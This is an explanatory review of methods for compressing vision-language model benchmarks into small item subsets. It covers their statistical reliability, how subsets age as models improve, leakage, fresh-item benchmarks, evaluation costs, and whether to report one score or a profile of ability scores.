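Yauney and colleagues measured gaps of 2 points or less at about 250 items, close to the right-hand column. Models with similar scores on these leaderboards presumably give many of the same answers, perhaps because many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Distinguishing unrelated models would take more items. The top row also applies roughly to PRIMEBench's 100-item categories, whose scores can probably distinguish only models several points apart.

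A subset's rank correlation may not reflect how large a score gap it needs to separate two models. Ten items chosen by Anchor Points needed a gap of about 6 points on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, but their Kendall's τ was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA. GPQA has more pairs of models that are too close to separate, because scores on the full benchmark range only from 21 to 45, compared with 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard. On MMLU-Pro, ten items chosen by tinyBenchmarks had the same τ as ten chosen at random, but the random items needed a much larger gap.

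Yauney and colleagues then looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, a typical group for a developer to compare. Most scored between 27 and 40 on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to order a pair reliably, so those pairs were in doubt. A subset will still often order a close pair correctly by chance, so not all of these comparisons come out wrong. With 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs in doubt.

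A model's position in the ranking also matters. The best of these models differed by more than 5 points from two thirds of the others, while a model in the middle differed by that much from only one third. A small subset can therefore identify a clear leader and still put the models in the middle in the wrong order.

Choosing items to suit one benchmark was a smaller problem. Yauney and colleagues selected items from one half of each benchmark and checked whether those items predicted rankings on the other half. The results were almost unchanged when they selected from the benchmark as a whole, and slightly worse when they selected within each subject.

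### Better items or a better estimate?

Selection methods often both choose the items and convert the answers into an estimate of the full score. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested these steps separately and found that the conversion matters more. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, mostly text-only, with results from at least 83 models on each. They used a random three quarters of the models to set up each method and the rest to test it. The table gives the average error of the estimated full score in percentage points.

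| Method | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks (anchors and IRT combined) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The regression learns a weight for each chosen item from earlier models, whose full scores are available, and applies those weights to a new model's answers. With 50 random items, this cuts the average error from 4.8 points to 2.9. Searching 10,000 subsets for the best items reduces the error only to 2.7, and tinyBenchmarks, which chooses items more elaborately, has an error of 3.3.

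In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's averages, regression with 50 items has an error of 2.9 points, lower than the 3.3 points of random sampling with 100. These averages do not support their conclusion that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Doubling a random sample reduces its error by only about 30%, and switching to regression reduces it by more. Running more items is still reasonable for a developer who has no earlier results, because it gives much of the same benefit.

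The regression assumes that new models resemble the earlier ones, and it fails for models that are much stronger. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend a safer estimate called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It predicts the new model's result on every item from earlier models' results, then uses those predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = average on the subset + ((N − n) / N) × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the subset)

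Here N is the number of items in the benchmark and n the number in the subset. Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 items and gets 60% right. If the predictions average 55% on those 50 items and 65% on the rest, the subset was probably harder than the rest, and the estimate rises to 60 + 0.95 × 10 = 69.5%. If the predictions are useless, they should average about the same on both sets and change the estimate little. With 50 items, the average error was 3.3 points, the same as for tinyBenchmarks.

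More recent work tries to use even fewer answers. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) tests a method with one question and with eight. The method represents each model by embeddings of its written responses, which carry more information than a right or wrong mark, and it can use earlier models that answered different questions. The paper proves that the method needs no more questions than methods restricted to models that answered the same questions.

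However, a more accurate score estimate does not always mean a better ranking. Yauney and colleagues found that, with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random sampling but could separate models that were closer together in score.

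## Do subsets stay valid for newer and stronger models?

A subset chosen from earlier models' answers contains the items that separated those models. As models improve, they start to solve nearly all of these items. The items that could separate the new models are often ones the selection left out because no earlier model could solve them. The full suite still contains those items, so a subset can stop separating models before the suite does.

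### How items gain and lose value

The table shows how four made-up items change as models improve. It lists the variance of each item's scores among models of similar ability, which can be at most 0.25. The values come from the IRT curve with a discrimination of 1.

| Share of current models that solve the item | Variance now | After a rise of 1 in ability | After a rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
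| 95% | 0.05 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The item that half of the models solve is the most useful one now, but after the larger rise 95% of models solve it, so it separates very few of them. The most useful item is then the one that only 3% solve today. Variance selection would almost never pick that item today. If 30 models each have a 3% chance of solving it, there is a 40% chance that none does, and its variance is then zero.

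Random sampling does not have this bias. If a tenth of a benchmark's items are unsolved, about a tenth of a random subset will be too. A random subset separates current models less sharply, but it should stay useful for about as long as the full benchmark.

### Setting hard items aside

Joshi and colleagues reserve up to 20% of each DatBench subset for unsolved items that passed their judge. All 27 of their models failed the same 20,408 items, and the judge rejected 14,514 of these (71%), leaving 5,894 across nine capabilities. A subset of 5,000 items could include 1,000 unsolved ones, but six of the nine capabilities have fewer than that. Reading text in everyday scenes has only 205.

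The reserve also uses computation without helping to compare current small models. Thinking models used nearly three times as many tokens on wrong answers as on right ones. If such a model fails every item in the reserve and solves half of the others, a reserve of 20% of the items uses about 27% of the tokens.

The models that failed these items had only 1 to 10 billion parameters, and larger models may already solve many of them. Joshi and colleagues expect different items to be the most discriminating for larger models and longer reasoning. They plan a live version that recomputes the subsets periodically. New subsets would contain different items, so someone would have to rerun the older models to keep the scores comparable.

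Ok and colleagues instead release a separate set of 1,653 hard items, which they call the Capability Frontier. An item qualifies if its mean score is at most 0.5 in each of their ten model families and at least 0.10 over all models. The lower limit excludes items that almost every model fails. They rank the 16,692 remaining items by variance multiplied by one minus the mean score, and keep the highest. For items scored as either right or wrong, this product is highest when a third of the models solve the item. In the table above, such an item gains a little value after a small rise in ability and loses most of it after a large one. The set may therefore help with the next generation of models, but probably not with several generations.

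On these items, Qwen3-VL-8B is still about 18 points ahead of Qwen-VL-Chat, compared with 30 points on the full pool. Ok and colleagues have not tested whether the set will separate future models. PRIMEBench has no judge to remove items with wrong reference answers, so some of its items may be hard only because of those errors. The share of faulty items should be lower than the 71% in DatBench, which ran its judge only on items that every model had failed.

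### Freezing the choice of benchmarks

Ok and colleagues tested whether a choice of benchmarks stays valid for newer models. They found release dates for 203 of the 265 VLMs on the OpenVLM Leaderboard. Using the 132 oldest, they chose the five of 14 benchmarks that best reproduced the overall ranking: AI2D, MathVista, MME, MMMU and OCRBench. They then kept these five fixed and added newer models. The table covers only models with scores on at least seven benchmarks.

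| Models ranked | Correlation for the frozen five | Average for all sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| 126 oldest, used for the choice | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| 150, with some newer models | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| 181, with all newer dated models | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| 55 newer dated models alone | 0.989 | not reported |
| 231, with undated models added | 0.971 | 0.962 |

The third row is weak evidence about new models, because 126 of its 181 models were used to choose the five benchmarks. The row for the 55 newer models is a better test, and its correlation of 0.989 corresponds to a typical error of just over two places. However, about 12% of all possible sets of five benchmarks did at least as well on those models, so this result did not depend on finding an exceptional set. The five benchmarks are also part of the 14-benchmark ranking, which raises every figure in the table.

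Adding the undated models makes the result less encouraging. The typical error grows from about 8 places among 181 models to 16 among 231, while the best possible set of five would still have reached 0.988. The dates come from Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, so models that companies offer only through their own services may have no date. If many of the undated models are commercial, the frozen choice may work less well for the models that usually lead the rankings. Ok and colleagues do not break down this group.

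This test supports keeping the same benchmarks for some time. Because it used every item of each benchmark, it provides no evidence about keeping the same small subset of items.

### Freezing the choice of items

In an appendix to the same paper, Ok and colleagues tested item selection by using their 15 oldest models to choose 5% of the items in each category, then ranking the 15 newest models on those items. The table compares the result with those from the random splits in the previous section.

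| Method | Random splits, average of 20 | Chosen on the oldest, tested on the newest |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMEBench | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Anchor Points | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| IRT | 0.909 | 0.915 |
| Highest variance | 0.906 | 0.889 |
| DatBench (point-biserial correlation) | 0.894 | 0.854 |
| DISCO | 0.781 | 0.780 |

Most methods did about as well on newer models as on a random half. The point-biserial correlation dropped most clearly, to 0.854, which is close to its worst result in the 20 random splits. This fits the ageing mechanism, since the method picks the items that best separated the older models. But the right-hand column comes from a single split, and results normally differ by 0.01 to 0.03 between splits.

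The cleaning and the category pools also used answers from all 30 models, including the newest, so only the final choice of items was frozen. Newer models are also not always stronger. The panel's recent models include small ones such as Gemma4-E2B, which may score well within the range of the older models.

### Stronger models are a harder test

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested the effect of model strength separately, on text-only models. When they fitted their 11 prediction methods on weaker models and applied them to stronger ones, the predictions became markedly less accurate. Few methods still beat the plain average over a random sample. Augmented inverse propensity weighting, the correction described in the previous section, beat it consistently but modestly. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that prediction fails where developers most need it, on new models of unknown ability.

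A more recent method may share this weakness. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) selects items whose results are closely related to the full score but not to one another, then predicts the score by regression. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the items, the method predicted scores and rankings better than established methods, but it performed poorly with results from very few models.

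Their regression could still underestimate a model that is much stronger than the earlier ones. They use ridge regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid fitting coincidences, and this pulls predictions towards the earlier models' average score. If that average is 50% and the pull removes a fifth of the distance to it, a model with a true score of 80% gets an estimate of 74%. Taking a plain average of the model's scores on random items does not introduce this bias.

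A new kind of model can also cause errors. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares ways of judging answers, not item subsets, but it includes a similar test over time. Among eight newer models, its predictions were less accurate for the five reasoning models than for the other three. The predictions carried over to closed commercial models to varying degrees.

### Leakage and tuning

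A public subset can also lose value because its items leak into training data, much of which developers collect from the web. If items leak at random, the subset loses no more value than the full suite on average, because the same share of items leaks from each.

Tuning to test items inflates the score on a subset more than the score on the full suite. If a model solves 60% of a 1,000-item subset and then memorises 50 random items from it, it gains about 20 correct answers, or 2 percentage points. At the same starting accuracy, memorising 50 random items from a 100,000-item suite would add only 0.02 points.

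Scores can become inflated even if nobody trains on the items. For example, a developer might test 20 equally good checkpoints on the same 1,000 items and keep the one with the highest score. If any two checkpoints differ on 10% of the items, sampling error will make the winner's score about 1.3 points too high on average. Testing the winner on a fresh subset removes this error, and compression leaves plenty of unused items to draw from. A fresh subset does not solve leakage, since the unused items are usually public too.

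The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score. PRIMEBench's hallucination category could be an example, since its AMBER items apparently don't penalize invented objects. A developer could raise that score by training a model to list more objects, even if some are not in the image.

### Replacing the items

A benchmark can limit leakage by changing its items regularly. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo et al., 2024) uses questions generated from recent scientific papers, which earlier models cannot have seen in training. GPT-4o writes questions about the figures and tables. A text-only model then tries each question several times without the image, and the researchers discard the roughly 30% it consistently gets right. Claude Sonnet checks the remaining answers against the images. According to a manual check,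 this step reduced the proportion of wrong reference answers by 38.5% but also removed about 6% of the valid items.

The first version has 16,328 questions from 250 papers. Running every older model on each new version would be expensive, so Shabtay and colleagues reduce the number of models instead of the number of items:

1. All new models and a few older ones answer the new items.
2. An IRT model uses the older models' abilities, estimated from earlier versions, to work out how hard the new items are.
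3. It then predicts how the remaining older models would have scored.

They use the simplest form of IRT, in which every item has a discrimination of 1. Suppose all the new items are equally hard and a re-tested model with an ability of 0 solves 38% of them. Their difficulty is then about 0.5, so we can predict, without running it on the new items, that a model with an ability of 2 should solve about 82% of them.

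Shabtay and colleagues choose which older models to re-test by taking items from the previous version, ranging from easy to hard, and finding a model whose ability is close to each item's difficulty. With up to 19 models in the comparison, re-testing three to five was generally enough to predict the other models' scores and the overall ranking, avoiding roughly 75% to 85% of the runs. Predictions for individual scientific fields were less accurate, partly because each field has fewer items.

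Some rankings changed considerably on the fresh items. Two versions of InternLM-XComposer, an open VLM, ranked more than four places below their average on DocVQA, ChartQA and AI2D. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could the different task, since a model may read ordinary charts better than figures from research papers.

The models used to build a benchmark can also influence the ranking. Claude Sonnet was used to remove questions whose reference answers it disagreed with, and it then came first by a wide margin, with 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables. The ranking stayed the same when Shabtay and colleagues used Claude to write the questions and GPT-4o to check them. But Claude was used to build both versions, so this does not fully rule out an advantage.

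New items are not necessarily harder. The distribution of difficulty stayed stable across LiveXiv's versions, which makes the versions easier to compare but does not prevent saturation. Once most models can answer this type of question, new examples of it will no longer distinguish between those models.

### Testing today's leading models

The evidence for choosing VLM items comes mainly from small open models. DatBench's panel only includes models up to 10 billion parameters, and PRIMEBench's 30 models are all open-weight, the largest with about 31 billion. Neither selection has been shown to separate current leading models, and the results for stronger text-only models are a reason for caution. Leading models also increasingly work as agents, which can run code and inspect an image repeatedly before answering.

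Two tests from November 2026 measure this kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks on scientific images, such as estimating a protein's molecular weight from a spot on a gel. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are correct. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), developed by Google DeepMind, has 200 private tasks. Agents use files such as engineering drawings and clinical scans to produce reports, spreadsheets or slides, and a model grades the results against about 70 criteria per task.

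The launch articles give overall scores on both tests for two models. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% on VIALS-AA and 54% on MKA, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and 53%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads MKA with 57%, but it was released after the VIALS-AA launch results, so we can't tell from them whether it also leads VIALS-AA.

Evaluation costs vary widely between models. On VIALS-AA, one attempt at a task costs $0.02 with GPT-6 Luna and $1.77 with Grok 4.7, a nearly 99-fold difference. Running all 161 tasks three times costs less than $10 with Luna and about $855 with Grok. On MKA, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.11 per task and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $31.97, which comes to about $6,400 for Fable on all 200 tasks. Running only 50 of them would save about $4,800 on Fable but less than $170 on Sol.

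Such a cut quickly makes small differences impossible to measure reliably. If Gemini and Opus differ on a fifth of the VIALS-AA tasks, the standard error of their 3-point gap is 3.5 points with all 161 tasks. With 40 tasks it would be about 7 points, and the subset would put two models with a true 3-point gap in the wrong order about one time in three. For a larger gap, such as Gemini's 19-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, 40 tasks would usually be enough to separate the models.

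MKA's many criteria do not solve this problem, because the criteria for one task all depend on the same files and the same piece of work. If results within a task correlate at 0.2, 200 tasks provide at most as much information as 1,000 independent criteria, and 50 tasks provide at most as much as 250. Cutting the tasks from 200 to 50 would then raise the standard error of a score near 55% from at least 1.6 points to at least 3.1, while the top three models are within about 4 points of one another.

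Running each VIALS-AA task once instead of three times would also cut the cost to a third, but it could not show which tasks a model solves reliably. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solve about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solves only 45% in all three attempts and Astra 63%.

A new test also has results from only a few models, so there is little data for choosing tasks based on how models answered them. A random sample with a fixed number of tasks from each field is safer. A developer could run that sample first, then run the remaining tasks only if the models' scores are close.

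## If a small subset reproduces the ranking, why not report one score?

Developers usually publish a long table of benchmark scores with each new VLM. A small subset that puts models in nearly the same order as the full suite may not justify replacing that table with one score, because two models with the same average can have very different abilities. There is substantial evidence for using a single score, but much of it shows only that an average is easy to reproduce.

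### The case for one score

Ok and colleagues put the scores of their 30 models in PRIMEBench's 18 categories into one matrix and used singular value decomposition to measure how much of it a few patterns could reproduce. Each pattern consists of one number per model and one per category. The products of these numbers approximate the whole matrix as closely as possible for the first pattern, and what the earlier patterns leave over for each later one. Each pattern has a singular value, and its share of the matrix's "energy" is the square of that value divided by the sum of all the squares. For two standardised benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6, the first pattern holds 80% of the energy and the second 20%.

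The top five singular values of PRIMEBench's matrix account for 97.6% of the total. If all 18 were equal, five would account for only 28%. With 30 models, chance would raise that share to more than half even if the categories were unrelated, but 97.6% is still far higher.

Random sets of five benchmarks also rank models fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.962 on the OpenVLM Leaderboard. Scores on some benchmarks help predict scores on others. Studies of text-only models have found that one hidden variable explains most of the differences in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. If all these tests measure mostly the same thing, reporting each score separately adds little information.

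### What the singular values leave open

The first pattern may hold most of the energy, so the 97.6% does not mean that VLMs have five separate abilities. What that pattern represents depends on how Ok and colleagues standardised the scores, and their descriptions allow two readings. The method standardises each benchmark across models, but the caption for the singular values describes the matrix as "per-model z-normalised".

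If they standardised each category across models, a strong model would have high values in nearly every column, and the first pattern would mostly reflect general strength. If they standardised each model's scores across categories, its general strength would disappear, but every model would still tend to score low in hard categories and high in easy ones, so the first pattern would mostly reflect category difficulty. A common component could dominate under either reading. Given the other figures they report, the first pattern could hold as much as 87% of the energy.

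The remaining 2.4% of the energy could also matter. If each category is standardised across models, each of the 18 categories contributes 5.6% of the energy. If nearly all of the missing energy fell in one category, the five patterns would miss about two fifths of the differences between models in that category.

The number of patterns also changes with the data analysed, so it is not a clean count of abilities. Ok and colleagues needed four patterns to capture 95% of the energy before item selection, but seven for the same categories after reducing each to about 5% of its items. They attribute the increase to sampling noise and to the selection of items that separate models. When they analysed individual benchmarks on the OpenVLM Leaderboard, the top five patterns captured only 86% to 89% of the energy, and reaching 95% took eight or nine of the 13 or 14 patterns.

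### Why an average is easy to reproduce

The result for random sets of five does not require the benchmarks to agree closely. If all pairs of k standardised benchmarks have the same correlation r, the average of m of them correlates with the average of all k at

√( [(1 + (k − 1)r) / k] ÷ [(1 + (m − 1)r) / m] )

The table applies this to five benchmarks out of 14, as on the OpenVLM Leaderboard.

| Correlation between any two benchmarks | Correlation between the average of five and the average of all 14 |
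|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.6 between benchmarks is enough to produce the observed 0.96. But two benchmarks that correlate at 0.6 share only 36% of their variance, so a model's result on one only roughly predicts its result on the other. Averaging cancels many of these differences, which is why the overall ranking changes little when most of the benchmarks are removed. Ok and colleagues similarly note that the mean is only one combination of their matrix's columns, so a few categories can preserve the ranking by the mean even if the matrix contains other patterns.

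Predicting a left-out benchmark is a harder test, because the target is something other than the average. Ok and colleagues predicted left-out benchmarks from 13 or 14 others. They varied the number of models used to fit the regression and averaged the error on the remaining models over 30 random splits.

A regression fitted to only one model can do no better than predict that model's score for every other model. If scores follow a bell curve, predicting the average score of all models would give an error 1/√2 times as large. The middle column below uses this ratio to estimate the error of that simple baseline. All errors are in percentage points.

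| Benchmark to predict | Error after fitting on one model | Guessing the average (estimate) | Error after fitting on the most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench | 11.4 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| BLINK | 11.9 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| ScienceQA | 16.8 | 11.9 | 6.2 |
| TextVQA | 21.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |

The other benchmarks reduce the error by roughly half for three of the targets and by about a third for TextVQA. More data may not help much, since the error for MMT-Bench was the same with 64 models as with 128. Some of the remaining error is noise, and some presumably reflects skills that the other benchmarks don't test.

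### Weights can decide the winner

Suppose model X scores 90 on charts and 50 on hallucination, while model Y scores 60 and 80. A higher hallucination score means fewer invented objects.

| Model | Charts | Hallucination | Equal weights | Charts count double | Hallucination counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 70 | 76.7 | 63.3 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 70 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

The two models have the same mean score, but doubling the weight on either skill produces a clear winner. More test items would not settle which model is better, because that depends on the job. X suits an analyst who reads sales charts, and Y suits an app that describes photographs to blind people.

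Real models come close to this example. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* profiles several small VLMs, including R-4B, a reasoning model that scores 43.4% on mathematics and 11.4% on spatial reasoning, and GLM-4.1V-9B, which scores 17.4% and 36.8%. Their averages over the two abilities are 27.4% and 27.1%.

Averaging ranks instead of scores introduces another problem, because adding models to the comparison can reverse the order of two models already in it. Suppose A beats B on two benchmarks out of three and B beats A on the third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two more models, C and D, then join and finish behind both A and B on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A falls from second to fourth on the third benchmark, so its average rank becomes 2, which is worse than B's unchanged 1.67.

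| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C and D join | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before C and D join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after C and D join | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B, after C and D join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

A leads at first and B leads afterwards, although neither model's answers have changed. Rankings based on average standardised scores can flip too, because new models change each benchmark's standard deviation and so how much a given gap counts. The plain mean score avoids this problem.

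### Strong models differ in more specific ways

A single score describes a group of models best when they differ widely in general strength. Suppose each ability score is the sum of a model's general strength and an independent part specific to that ability. If general strength has a standard deviation of 15 points and each specific part has a standard deviation of 5, two abilities correlate at 15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90. Among models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.26, because the specific differences are as large as before but now determine most comparisons.

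Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues, who compared the four mathematics benchmarks, found that results on MMBench's sub-abilities agree less among the 50 best models than among the 50 worst. Among the best models, some sub-abilities still overlap strongly, such as recognising the emotion in an image and recognising social relations. Celebrity recognition overlaps little with the others, which the researchers think is because it relies more on knowledge than on perception.

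Among the best models, scores for recognising an image's topic or scene also have low rank correlations with scores for other skills. The correlations are higher when Zhang and colleagues use Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves. This could happen if most strong models score nearly the same, so that tiny differences change their order, while a few weaker models create a clear overall trend. A low rank correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of a separate ability. Zhang and colleagues recommend excluding models that do poorly on every skill from such analyses, because they make different skills look more alike.

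Joshi and colleagues correlated scores on DatBench's nine capabilities across 26 VLMs and found larger differences between abilities. General question answering correlates at 0.90 with charts and 0.76 with mathematics. But mathematics correlates at −0.19 with spatial reasoning, and grounding correlates at −0.19 with reading text in scenes and −0.29 with document understanding. They interpret this pattern as a trade-off between reasoning and perception, and suggest that training for reasoning can make a model worse at recognizing what is in the image.

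With only 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.29 runs from about −0.61 to 0.11, so there may be no trade-off. But the interval excludes the strong positive correlation we would expect if one ability determined both scores. Dividing abilities into reasoning and perception is also too simple, because grounding and reading text both depend on perception, yet scores on the two don't rise together.

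"Thinking" models may contribute to the negative correlations. They scored about 37% higher than their ordinary versions on mathematics and 11% higher on charts, but 54% lower on reading text in scenes and 48% lower on documents. Joshi and colleagues attribute the losses to long, unproductive chains of reasoning. Raising the 4,096-token limit might change the result. A developer who looked only at an average could have missed the gains and the losses.

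Which items are hard also depends on the model family. On the 9,377 items of PRIMEBench's released suite, the correlation between two families' average item scores ranges from 0.12 to 0.46. These figures probably understate the agreement on ordinary items, because PRIMEBench favours items that about half of the models solve and leaves out many that are easy or hard for every model.

### What a general factor means

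Factor analysis models the correlations between tests using a few hidden variables, called factors. A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on a factor. In the analysis of 156 language models, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors to 29 models, but the fit fell below the usual standard in social science, which they attributed to the small sample.

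The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests researchers include. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) therefore used a larger matrix of 60 language models and 44 tasks and checked whether the factors stayed stable when some tasks or models were missing. Without this check, a factor may reflect one group of similar tests more than an ability that matters elsewhere.

A dominant factor also does not have to be a single ability. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) disabled selected parameters in three language models to estimate how much each of ten benchmarks depends on each of ten abilities. Most benchmarks drew on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels drew on different mixtures. When benchmarks share abilities, the overlap alone can produce a general factor. Suppose each benchmark depends equally on seven of ten unrelated abilities, chosen at random. Two benchmarks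 then share 4.9 abilities on average, so they correlate at about 0.7, and the first component of ten such benchmarks explains about 73% of the variance. That is close to the 75% in the study of 156 models, although the example includes no general ability.

Scoring can also add to the common component. A Qwen model wrote most of the reference answers for the document benchmark of Gabburo and colleagues. After adjusting for model size, they found that Qwen models led by 8.7 points on tasks that compare an answer with a reference, but by only 2.7 on two tasks scored in other ways. Part of the Qwen models' apparent general advantage may therefore come from answering in a style similar to the references. Gabburo and colleagues also found some evidence of narrower abilities, since scores on tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of transcription, remained correlated after they controlled for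 general quality.

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early factor analysis of VLMs in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* They fine-tuned four models on each of 23 tasks and measured how this changed performance on 29 test tasks. They expected tasks that need the same skill to benefit from the same training. One general factor dominated captioning and question answering, so they removed its influence before looking for others.

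Tiong and colleagues then found six more factors. One covered captioning, two contrasted free-form with multiple-choice answers, two separated reading text from reasoning, and one covered spatial reasoning. The two answer-format factors show that a statistical pattern does not always reflect a visual skill. However, when they analysed free-form and multiple-choice questions separately, they found similar groups in both, including one for knowledge and one for reading text.

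Answer length had a surprisingly strong effect. Training on tasks with answers of one to three words usually hurt performance on tasks with answers of more than 40 words, and vice versa. These results describe how training on one task affects another in four models from 2023, so they may not match the differences between today's finished models. The factors fitted on three of the models also transferred poorly to the fourth, BLIP-2, which was the best trained.

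### Assembling a test for each ability

A fixed list of scores has its own weakness, because the available benchmarks may not match what a user needs. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, pool the items of many benchmarks and build a new test for each request:

1. A user enters a topic, such as Kirchhoff's law, or filters the items by subject or type of task.
2. The system retrieves matching items, using embeddings to find those close to the topic.
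3. Each item ranks the models that have answered it, whatever scoring rule it uses.
4. A statistical model combines these rankings into one for the requested ability.

The statistical model, called Plackett–Luce, gives each AI model a strength γ. The chance that A does better than B on an item is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), so strengths of 3 and 1 give A a 75% chance. In longer rankings, each place, starting from first, goes to one of the remaining models with probability proportional to its strength. Fitting finds the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely. The AI models don't all have to answer the same items, as long as enough comparisons link them. If A and B share some items and B and C share others, the method can still compare A with C.

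Ghosh and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with rankings by mean score. Kendall's τ was 0.88 and 0.99 on two text-only collections, but only 0.80 and 0.64 on two VLM collections. For the 14 models in the last collection, a τ of 0.64 means that the two rankings disagree on about 16 of 91 pairs. Benchmark size may explain some of the disagreement, since every item counts as a vote in ONEBench, while the mean score weights benchmarks equally. The agreement stayed about the same when 95% of the data were missing, so the method needs few results, and missing data can't explain why it disagrees with the mean.

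The researchers also argue that, under Plackett–Luce, other models do not affect the relative order of two models on an item. This is true of the probabilities, but adding models can still change the fitted ranking. In the earlier example with three benchmarks, after C and D join, B wins seven of its nine pairwise comparisons and A wins six. Fitting strengths to those comparisons puts B first, as the average rank does.

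Ghosh and colleagues tested whether rankings change by topic. They retrieved items for each of 40 concepts and compared the ranking on each set with the ranking over the whole pool. They also drew random samples of the same size to measure how much disagreement comes from having few items. The table gives the average Kendall's τ with the overall ranking.

| Items | Random sample | Items on one concept |
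|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Rankings for single concepts agree less with the overall ranking than rankings from random samples do at every size, so the difference is not just sampling noise. But with 100 items, noise accounts for most of the disagreement, since τ falls by 0.22 for a random sample and by another 0.10 for a concept. Some of that extra drop could come from the format of the retrieved items, because items on one concept may come from only a few benchmarks. A user who asks for a narrow test with few items could mistake noise for a model's speciality.

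ONEBench still produces one ranking per request, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that this can hide important differences. A ranking also cannot show whether the best model is good enough for the job.

### When to report one number and when to report a profile

A single score is enough to discard models that are far behind or to notice that a training run has failed. It also works when a user knows how much each ability matters and weights the score accordingly. If one model leads in every ability, it wins under any positive weights. A developer can check whether the winner depends on the weights by recalculating the score with several plausible sets. If the winner changes, the developer should publish the separate scores.

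A profile is necessary when a model has to meet a minimum standard. If an application requires a hallucination score of 70, model X fails because it scores 50, however well it reads charts. Profiles are also more useful for choosing between leading models and for checking whether a change in training has improved one ability but worsened another.

Measuring a profile of category scores accurately takes many more items than measuring their average. Suppose a model gets 70% of the items right in each of 18 categories. With 100 random items per category, or 1,800 in total, the standard error is 1.1 points for the average but 4.6 points for each category score. Reducing the standard error to 1.1 points in every category would take about 32,400 items. The 1,800 items can reveal large weaknesses, but two equally good models would differ by more than two standard errors of the difference in about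 one of the 18 categories by chance.

PRIMEBench's category rankings vary in quality for a similar reason. On held-out models, 13 of the 18 categories reach a correlation of at least 0.90 with their full pools, but others fall short, such as academic knowledge at 0.85. Ok and colleagues advise anyone who needs precise results in the weakest categories to keep more items or run the full benchmark. A developer can do this for the one or two abilities that matter most for a particular use and use small samples for the rest.
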